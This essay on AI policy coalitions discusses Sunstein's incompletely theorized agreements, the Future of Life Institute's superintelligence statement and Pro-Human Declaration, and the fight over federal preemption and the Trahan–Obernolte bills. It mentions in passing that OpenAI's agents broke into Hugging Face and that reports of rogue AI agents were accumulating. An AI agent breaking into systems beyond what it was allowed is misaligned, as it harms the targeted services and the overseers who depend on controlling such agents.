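Suppose a factory has poisoned a neighbour's well. One judge thinks the owner wronged the neighbour, another wants factories to be more careful in future, and a third follows what earlier courts did in similar cases. All three can order the owner to pay, and can write that anyone who carelessly pollutes a neighbour's water owes compensation. They don't have to decide what justice is first, so the neighbour can get a timely ruling.

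Sunstein observes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Judges who would never agree about property rights, for example, can often agree about a particular well. He considers this kind of agreement an important source of social stability and a way for people with very different beliefs to show one another respect.

Courts have an advantage here because a judge decides a specific dispute about something that has already happened, and a later court can narrow the rule if it works badly. People writing rules for AI systems that don't exist yet have fewer particulars to agree on.

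### Stix and Maas's proposal for AI

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed the same approach for AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). The research community appeared divided between people concerned with near-term problems, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, and people concerned with long-term ones, such as the dangers of far more capable systems. Stix and Maas thought people exaggerated the split, but that it could become real if enough people believed in it. If the two groups competed for officials' attention, officials might start treating both as interest groups.

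Their evidence is historical. In 2003, a dispute between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of the field, and researchers missed a chance to push for responsible development. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for experiments that recombine DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to agreed policy goals and helped prepare the way for the arms control treaty of 1972.

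The missile case is an odd precedent for this proposal because the scientists were united partly by a theory. They had worked out a new understanding of nuclear deterrence and persuaded officials of it. Their success does suggest that a united group has more influence. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas also mention, is a better example, since governments with very different ideas about where rights come from adopted it.

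They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when people share an urgent practical problem and probably can't resolve their disagreement soon. Their candidates include norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection against AI-enabled disinformation, and limits on systems that watch and manipulate people. Someone worried about surveillance today could support those limits to protect privacy, while someone worried about the distant future could support them to keep one generation or party from using AI to make its own values permanent.

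Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to such an agreement. It can be brittle, especially if AI changes quickly, because its supporters haven't examined their underlying disagreement and so don't know which new question will reopen it. It can also end a useful argument too early, since two groups that settle on one policy may never discover that they would both have preferred another if they had kept talking. The proposal also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute.

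Stix and Maas are most worried about agreements on vague principles. A government can't enact "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" as it could a certification scheme that requires specified safety tests. People who have signed such a statement may also feel less need to argue about what it means, which would leave them with neither a policy nor an honest debate. Stix and Maas therefore propose keeping every agreement close to specific measures.

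Stix and Maas's labels fit less well than they did in 2021. On Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast, what Stix and Maas called a long-term concern is now about events expected next year. This makes action more urgent, but events may also soon settle part of the disagreement. The case for setting theoretical disagreements aside is therefore stronger for questions that will stay open, such as how much control people would keep over a superintelligence, than for whether AI research is speeding up.

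### The argument from legitimacy

Stix and Maas mostly promise influence. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern, which came up earlier in connection with SB 1047, is what a government has a right to do. Written out in steps, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The state should not restrict people's freedom on premises that reasonable people can reject.
2. World models of AI are premises of this kind.
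3. So the state should not restrict AI on the strength of one world model.
4. If it restricts AI at all, its reasons should be acceptable to people who hold different models.

Justifying a policy to people who disagree about why it is needed could require that they all accept the same reason, or only that each person has some reason of their own. Incident reporting meets the second requirement. It meets the first only if better accident statistics are a sufficient reason by themselves. Incompletely theorized agreements, in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the underlying reasons, are useful to someone who thinks the second requirement is enough.

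The claim about world models is easy to defend. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent, so they reject *AI 2027*'s model before considering probabilities. But many reasonable people reject Narayanan and Kapoor's model too.

The opening principle is more convincing for restrictions that are severe or hard to undo than as a rule for every law. Philosophers developed it mainly for disagreements about religion and morality, which nobody expects evidence to settle. A government that needed reasons nobody could reasonably dispute would pass very few laws. Reasonable economists disagree about the effects of a minimum wage, for example, and legislatures set one anyway. People who lose the vote usually accept the law's authority without accepting the reasons for it.

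Governments have also restricted products because of grave risks before experts agreed. In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in many spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the gases in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The ban was legitimate because of what officials knew when they acted, not because they turned out to be right. Scientists could test the chemistry in a laboratory, and manufacturers could use other propellants, so a mistaken ban would have cost fairly little. This is a good precedent for modest AI rules on incomplete evidence, but a weaker one for halting frontier development, where the mechanism is harder to test and a mistake would cost far more.

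Inaction also relies on a contested premise. If a government lets a company train an AI system that its developers might lose control of, the government is assuming that the risk is small or worth taking.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which seems partly right. A company barred from training a model certainly loses some freedom, while letting it train the model harms its neighbours only if AI is as dangerous as feared. That seems a good reason to require a stronger justification for a restriction than for a permission. But the permission isn't neutral, because it exposes the neighbours to that risk. A factory owner, for example, can't defeat a pollution rule just by finding some reasonable people who think the fumes are harmless.

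The remaining principle is much like Dean Ball's rule that a more burdensome policy needs more confidence behind it. A treaty that stopped most training would need either reasons that hold under a wide range of models of AI development or much better evidence for one of those models.

### When agreement is evidence

Broad support might also justify a policy by showing that it is probably a good one. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and that likelihood increases with the number of voters.

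Suppose a policy is as likely to be good as bad, and each group that examines it endorses a good policy 60 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the policy is good by 1.5, raising the probability from 50 to 60 percent. Five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, to about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88 percent.

Coalitions often fall short of this. If four of the groups just trusted the fifth, their endorsements add no evidence and the probability is still 60 percent. If the organiser approached ten groups and the other five examined the policy and refused, the refusals cancel the endorsements and the probability returns to 50 percent. And if all five would endorse anything that hurt technology companies, whether or not it worked, their support isn't evidence.

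The groups may instead endorse the same phrase but understand it differently. Each group has then examined only its own version of the policy, so each of the five versions has one endorsement. If a government enacts one version, the other four groups may oppose it.

For their support to be good evidence that a policy would work, the groups also need to know something relevant to it. A teachers' union has seen what happens in classrooms, so its support for a limit on training runs is much weaker evidence than its support for a rule about chatbots in schools. Its support for the limit still shows that the union's leaders find it acceptable, which matters for legitimacy.

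### Conflationary alliances

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), Andrew Critch gave the name "conflationary alliance" to an alliance whose members interpret a shared term differently. Between 2008 and 2018, Critch talked to about thirty people, mostly academics, for one to three hours each about what they meant by "consciousness". Critch remembers 17 different answers, including introspection, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, being awake, and knowing where one's limbs are. When Critch told people what others had said, more than 80 percent seemed surprised.

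Nearly all of them valued whatever they meant by "consciousness", so they could all agree that conscious beings deserve protection. Critch argues that such an alliance grows because of the confusion. Defining the word precisely would split the alliance into smaller groups, so members of a lasting alliance tend to resist definitions, deliberately or out of habit.

This is weak as a study of consciousness. Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory. Critch also pushed people, often several times, to describe a structure instead of offering a synonym, and people pressed like that may describe the same thing differently. One reviewer on the forum voted against the post because of its methods but thought the concept valuable. The concept doesn't depend on the interviews. Critch mentions "safety" and "alignment" as words that might work the same way, but doesn't argue for this.

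A conflationary alliance is almost the reverse of what Sunstein described, because its members agree about a word but disagree about what to do. Sunstein's judges agree about the well despite disagreeing about justice. One can tell the two apart by naming a specific act and asking each supporter whether the policy would forbid it. People with an incompletely theorized agreement will give the same answer for different reasons.

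Some people who want to slow AI down worry that their own alliances would fail this test. Many people who hear about superintelligence picture a better chatbot, not a system that could outmanoeuvre governments. They may readily sign a statement and then be baffled by a proposal for international chip inspections.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has organised the two best-known tests of this worry. The first, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building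 it.

Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pope's adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

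Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes many of the prohibition's supporters on their reasons. Those reasons imply different answers to whether the prohibition should ever be lifted.

| Signatory | Reason for signing | Could the prohibition end? |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Scientists must learn to design AI that cannot harm people, in order to advance safely towards superintelligence | Yes |
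| Stuart Russell, AI researcher | Developers should have to take adequate safety measures; this is "not a ban" in the usual sense | Yes |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Creating superintelligent machines is dangerous, immoral and unnecessary | Probably not |
| Stephen Fry, actor | People could by definition neither understand nor control it | No, because nobody could meet the condition |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | Companies use the word for products that imitate people, exploit children and sell advertising | Unclear, since safe products could still do all this |

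Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same release that experts want to ban superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's explanation.

The institute has not defined the word consistently either. Next to the Statement, it describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks, while the Hardin release describes AI that outperforms all humans at *most* of them. A company could meet the second definition well before the first, so a regulator would have to know which applied.

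Still, the agreement is better than it looks in the table. Presumably all the signatories would oppose a company building a superintelligence now, with today's methods and public opinion. On that question they have an incompletely theorized agreement. They disagree about when a prohibition should end and how early in development it should begin. The second question has become more pressing since 2025, because someone may soon have to decide whether training AI to replace the best human researchers counts as developing superintelligence, and nothing in the Statement settles this.

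Dean Ball objected at the time that any workable version of the policy would require a global body with enormous power, and that nobody would enjoy signing it. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict. The two bans also differ in that a child labour law with the wrong age limit still protects some children, whereas a superintelligence ban with the wrong threshold might protect nobody, or might stop a great deal of useful AI.

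Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, said it wasn't a detailed policy proposal. The institute said it aimed to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each of them knows the others know it. A vague sentence is good enough for that purpose, but it doesn't show that 71,390 people support any particular law.

The demand for public buy-in also reverses the legitimacy argument. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, complained that AI developers have never asked humanity for permission. On this view, the developers are the ones acting on a premise that others reject, so they should carry the burden of proof. That burden could be very hard to meet. If enough scientists came to share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, there could hardly be a consensus on how to build it safely,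 and the prohibition would stay in force because of people who never thought it necessary.

Tegmark also said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure seems to come from the institute's poll, in which only 5 percent supported the current, unregulated development of AI. On a more direct question about superintelligence in the same poll, 64 percent said nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is a large majority, but about a third smaller than the one Tegmark cited.

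### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's next coalition agreed on much more. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America endorsed it. So did Bannon, Rice, Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing".

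People can support some of the principles for different reasons. One principle would deny AI systems legal personhood. A pastor might support it because only human beings have souls, a union because a company could hide behind an artificial "person", and a safety researcher because rights would make a dangerous system harder to switch off. All three would oppose a bill granting AI systems personhood. Another principle would require companies to test, before release, whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. Parents and psychiatrists can want that testing without agreeing about superintelligence.

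Supporters of other principles would disagree once they had to settle the details. Everyone can agree that people should share the prosperity from AI broadly, but they would disagree about a tax to achieve this. Another principle prohibits designing AI systems to "autonomously self-improve" and, unlike the one on superintelligence, has no exception for scientific consensus. Anthropic's AI already speeds up the company's own research. A strict reader might conclude that Anthropic should stop, while a less strict one might accept the research because people still direct it. The teachers' union may never have had to choose between these readings.

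In the Future of Life Institute's printed copy, the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute said in a note to its endorsement that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. Those are among the most costly for companies, so a legislator would want to know exactly what the endorsers had agreed to.

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how the coalition came together at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. About 90 people attended, without knowing beforehand who else was coming. They agreed surprisingly fast, and 94 percent approved even the least popular position in the Declaration. But the organisers had deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry, because Emilia Javorsky of the institute had often seen corporate interests take over such meetings. That may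 well have improved the conversation, but it makes the 94 percent figure weaker evidence, since the people most likely to object weren't there.

Some of the agreement seems independent. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been working in parallel without knowing it. The union had already written its own guardrails for AI in schools, so it brought its own knowledge of child safety. The list of endorsing organisations adds less support than its length suggests, because it includes duplicates, a travel website and a river club.

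The Future of Life Institute then tested the principles on voters. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports a February survey that asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. Sixty-nine percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Forced choices show which side people lean towards, but not how much they care. The Seismic Foundation, which itself endorsed the Declaration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk last among potential worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Many voters who support the prohibition may therefore have different reasons from the researchers who worry about extinction. That is fine in an incompletely theorized agreement, as long as both groups would still want the same prohibition once it was written down.

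Weingarten, one of the endorsers, described the Declaration as a starting point for putting pressure on lawmakers, who can ignore one union more easily than an alliance of unions, churches and political opponents. Joe Allen of the advocacy group Humans First hoped the Declaration would inspire a movement that nobody could engineer.

Humans First, which endorsed the Declaration, soon showed how fragile such an alliance can be. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the group brought together dozens of New Yorkers from left and right in March. A month later it announced that it was becoming an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" who would fight for an "America First AI policy". Such a policy could mean protecting American workers from automation, which the unions would welcome, or building superintelligence before China does, which the Declaration's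 principle against a superintelligence race would rule out.

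## What do coalitions do to the policies they carry?

Humans First and the unions may never agree on an AI policy, but they could still campaign together against a bill that both disliked, because allies only have to agree that a bill is bad to work to defeat it. Passing a bill would require them to agree on what goes into it and on what they will give up to get it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a safety group worried about catastrophic risks has allied with a children's group worried about chatbots and a union worried about jobs. The invented numbers show how much each group would gain or lose from three federal bills.

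| Bill | Safety group | Children's group | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws | −5 | −8 | −6 |
| Ban on some state AI laws, plus audits of AI companies | +8 | −3 | −2 |
| The same, plus child-safety rules and notice of AI layoffs | +8 | +2 | +1 |

All three groups oppose the first bill, and they can start campaigning without discussing their reasons. The second would benefit the alliance as a whole, but the children's group and the union would lose by it. If the safety group backs it anyway, it can't expect those two to help in the next fight, which gives them something close to a veto. The alliance could instead demand additions until every partner gains, as in the third bill. But employers who would have tolerated audits may fight the rule on layoffs, and the bill could lose more votes than it gains.

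### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium was a form of *preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, but it set no federal rules in their place. Senate rules bar such bills from including provisions that have little to do with the budget. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to avoid this restriction by making the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

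The moratorium's opponents had very different reasons. Civil-rights and consumer groups wanted to keep state protections for people whom AI systems assess for jobs, housing, healthcare and loans (*Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, a 2025 letter to Congress published by the National Consumer Law Center). *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that the moratorium would even block lawsuits over fraud and wrongful death. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) feared that it would damage public trust in AI. Several Republican governors defended their states' powers in a letter to the Senate majority leader, listed in a House Judiciary Committee hearing record.

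Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety, worked with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, warned that the moratorium could remove transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. Of these, only the transparency requirements have much to do with catastrophic risk.

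Supporters of the moratorium tried to split the opposition. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians, and she briefly agreed with the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, on a five-year version that exempted laws for that purpose. She withdrew after advocates objected that the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they had lost.

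The example would lead us to expect this. The allies won without agreeing on an AI policy, and they still had none afterwards. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation*, written from the losing side, complained that America had chosen a patchwork of state rules over a clear national framework. The allies also had a reason to stay together, because the White House and its supporters kept trying to preempt state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* mentions another attempt in that year's defence bill, before the framework of March 2026.

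### A trade of state laws for federal safety rules

Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* (late 2025) argued for a "grand bargain" in which safety advocates would get federal regulation of the most advanced AI models and people who wanted faster progress would get preemption of state laws. Leicht had discussed the idea at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and found few attendees who would refuse the deal if they could simply write it into law. But they distrusted one another, and many had been on opposite sides over SB 1047.

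On 4 June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published something close to that bargain. Their Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, meaning that they wanted comments before introducing a bill. Under the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue would have to:

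- publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks
- report critical safety incidents to the federal government
- hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its plan reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

Fines could reach $1 million a day. The regulator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts CAISI's authorised funding at $100 million a year, compared with the $15 million it was getting.

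In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate the use of AI, and general laws, such as those on civil rights, would still apply. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) also limits CAISI's legal authority to three years. Each side would therefore have something to lose if Congress didn't return to the subject.

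The draft federal rules would have replaced state laws but added federal oversight of companies' frameworks and auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, whereas the draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks. Illinois requires audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors, who may compete by being lenient. Under the draft, federal officials could have written rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoked their licences.

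Few people liked the trade. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names two industry associations among its supporters, but the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). State legislators defended their own powers, and 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter that a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican organised with ARI's help (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

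The unions' response suggests that adding provisions for a partner doesn't always win its support. The draft had a title on workers and would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs. But in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, rejected any attempt to limit what states can do. The additions also created a procedural problem. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors split the bill because a single bill covering so much would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

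### The advertisements against Trahan

In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, MacKenzie announced two advertisements on the Monday before the draft came out. By then, Trahan had said publicly that she was working on a bill with preemption, more than forty civil society groups had written to object, and ARI and its partners had collected over 4,000 signatures in Massachusetts.

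*Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes a six-figure campaign. One advertisement showed civil rights marches from the 1960s, accused "AI oligarchs" of wanting to roll back civil rights, and said Trahan was "taking their side". The other played "Amazing Grace" over grim headlines. Leicht adds that one of the advertisements ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children and that the campaign didn't mention the draft's safety rules.

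Some of the fears didn't apply to the draft once it appeared. In May, a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026) had warned that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge pornography. But that law punishes people who share such images, and the draft didn't preempt laws on the use of AI. The civil rights advertisement had some basis, even though general civil rights laws would have survived. Bullock thinks courts would almost certainly have found that the draft preempted Colorado's AI law and some of California's rules on automated decisions.

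### Did the alliance decide for the safety groups?

Leicht thinks the safety groups rejected the draft because of two earlier decisions. They had bet that public concern and new state laws would bring better offers later, so they wanted to defeat early deals quickly. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that beat the moratorium. Most of its members, including child-safety groups and unions, would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk alone.

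Leicht admits to liking the draft, calls both decisions reasonable and thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway. Leicht sees a more lasting harm: the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or privacy may decide to keep quiet after seeing what happened to Trahan.

ARI's statements give this argument some support. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie quotes Carson's complaint that the draft turned a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Carson warns of harm to children, artists and civil rights, but doesn't assess whether the proposed audits would reduce catastrophic risk, which someone concerned mainly with that risk would have wanted to know.

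But people with no obligation to allies could also reject the trade of preemption for safety rules. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's safety rules but opposed its preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock, a legal researcher who works on catastrophic risk, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but concluded that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

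Bullock's reasoning concerns the draft's preemption of state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, wording that no earlier federal law uses. In a case about similar language, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. Courts could treat a state law on children's chatbots the same way if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. The preemption would also cover any stronger laws that states might pass by 2029, as AI became more dangerous.

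So the alliance may have affected the groups' counter-offer more than their verdict. Bullock said the trade would be very reasonable if the draft displaced only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with stronger federal ones. Most safety advocates would then probably support it or stay neutral. Carson said there were many ways to pass federal safeguards without removing state protections for children, civil rights and privacy, a demand that suited ARI's partners. The distrust Leicht described in late 2025 could also explain a flat refusal, since a safety group might fear that Congress would keep the preemption and never enforce the rest.

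### The case for refusing

The safety groups had a good argument about votes. To pass a deal that the safety groups liked and the unions hated, Democrats would have had to defy the unions, parents' groups and their own party's state legislators over an issue that few voters put first. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) called the backlash from Trahan's constituents a preview of what awaited other liberal Democrats who worked with Republicans on technology. Bullock wanted a bill urgently, but also thought it made no political sense to preempt state child-safety laws in return for a bill with no child-safety rules.

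The midterm elections in November strengthened that argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Unions and child-safety groups will matter more to the new majority than to the old one. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans, and a Republican president will have to sign the bill or Congress will have to override a veto. The alliance can help win over Democrats, but it has less to offer Republicans who mainly want preemption from an AI bill.

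The groups also predicted that delay would improve the terms. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Trahan and Obernolte introduced its frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The comparison below draws mainly on *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Only those on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with an exception for protecting minors |
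| Smallest company covered | Frontier developers for some duties, but $500 million in revenue for the main ones | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report violations of federal AI law | No protection |
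| Money for the regulator | $100 million a year | None |

The new exception for minors addressed a central complaint of the child-safety groups, and critics began to view the bill more favourably. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Bullock called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Encode, which had joined the petition against Trahan, called it meaningfully better than the draft, and Leicht thought it "worth going for". The office chose the friendliest quotations, but Encode's shift is real and suggests that the alliance was less rigid than Leicht feared, at least once the trade required its members to give up less. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) remained critical. In its *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Carson welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the preemption, and ARI criticised the lack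 of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement the campaign caused, and a quieter one might have achieved as much. Trahan's office attributed the narrower preemption to feedback, which presumably included the advertisements and letters but also included proposals like Bullock's. The new power to stop a model looks more like a response to the news that OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsors were plainly following the story.

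On 19 November, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reports. Carson had asked for almost exactly this in June. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier bills, none of which would override stronger state laws, and called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

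The groups' bet has worked so far on the wording of bills, but it has not produced a federal law. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes lawmakers busy with other things while reports of rogue AI agents accumulated. The delay also gave others time to make worse proposals. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably worse than existing law at keeping dangerous models off the market. Floor preemption may also have removed industry's reason to accept any bill, since companies would still face different rules in different states.

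Waiting has probably done little harm so far. The June draft gave companies a year to publish their safety plans and the government 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. Even if Congress had passed it at once, none of those duties would have been in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Waiting will do more harm if AI starts to replace the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect. A law passed in mid-2027 with the same deadlines would produce its first safety plans in mid-2028. A union that expects AI to spread over decades can wait for a better bill, but a safety group that accepts the forecast can't. If such a group assumes that waiting will help it, it is acting on its partners' world model instead of its own.

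### New York's 12th district

Alliances also form around candidates. In June 2026, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Public First, a network of political action committees linked to ARI, spent heavily to elect him, and Leading the Future, a rival group with money from AI investors and executives, spent heavily to defeat him. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom Leicht describes as the presumptive nominee from the start.

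The result shows that a great deal of money was not enough to beat the favourite in this race. It doesn't show that the industry's spending defeated Bores. If the money for him had raised his share of the vote by ten points and the money against him had lowered it by ten, the result would look the same as if neither campaign had changed any votes. Researchers could separate the two effects only by comparing many races, including some where one side did not spend. The result also doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety. Leicht says the primary attracted little attention, and voters may have chosen Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

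Leicht concludes instead that AI money tends to turn any race it enters into a fight about AI, which frightens politicians. According to Leicht, congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking a position. Even if they did so in the summer, AI was still an issue in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a seat after campaigning mainly against local data centres while also calling for a pause in AI development. The poll combined two issues, and Lawrence's voters may have cared more about data centres than about the pause. Even so, a demand from the AI safety movement reached Congress with the help of a local cause that had little to do with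 safety.

### One safety movement or several?

Leicht expects much more money to arrive soon, because many employees of AI companies will become rich when their companies go public. If most of it goes to a few organisations committed to the same alliance, Leicht thinks opponents will find them easy to attack. Leicht would like "an AI safety PAC in every backyard" (a PAC, or political action committee, raises money for election campaigns).

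Separate groups could talk to politicians who wouldn't listen to the existing ones. A heterodox Republican may avoid a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment, a moderate who likes technology may avoid the usual advocates of regulation, and a left-wing populist may avoid anyone connected to an AI company. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate probably needs support from more than one of these camps. Several groups could also back different policies, which is sensible when nobody knows which policy is best. Leicht accepts that the groups would sometimes fight one another, and that experienced political staff would want to choose their own tactics.

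The case for consolidation begins with the same facts about votes. If Democrats are going to write the law, and no Democrat can win against the unions, child-safety groups and the public as well as the industry, then money spent outside that alliance is mostly wasted. Leicht takes this argument seriously but replies that extra money soon stops helping. Politicians who have been persuaded to adopt a group's message still have to win elections, and Bores lost despite the $19 million spent to support him.

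Another advantage of a single large organisation is that a legislator who satisfies it can expect the attacks to stop, whereas one who satisfies one of ten small groups may still face advertisements from the other nine. An AI company that wanted a weak law could also win over whichever of the ten was easiest to please, then tell Congress that safety advocates supported its bill. The groups would be less independent than they looked if the same few hundred AI company employees paid for all of them. Leicht hopes that open disagreement among the groups would reassure people, but an opponent could still run advertisements about where the money came from.

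The safety groups have already tried a little of what Leicht recommends. In July, Encode praised the FRONTIER Act while ARI kept objecting to it, which showed Trahan that compromise could win support but that one group still wanted more. She then moved towards ARI's position. But ARI could afford a six-figure advertising campaign and had allies who would sign a petition. A small new organisation objecting alone would have been much easier to ignore.

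## Should advocates ask for what their model implies or for what can pass?

Even the strongest version of Trahan's bill would do far less than Plan A, under which America and China would pause training and then inspect each other's data centres for a decade. No legislature would vote for Plan A today. An advocate who believes the forecast behind it therefore has to decide whether to use the next meeting with a senator to discuss the treaty that the forecast implies or a bill that might pass.

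The people who wrote Plan A don't expect governments to adopt it. Dave Friedman reports that their individual estimates of its chances ranged from 3 to 15 percent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a range of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", and that broader wording may explain the higher figures. According to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's estimate rose from 15 to 18 percent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

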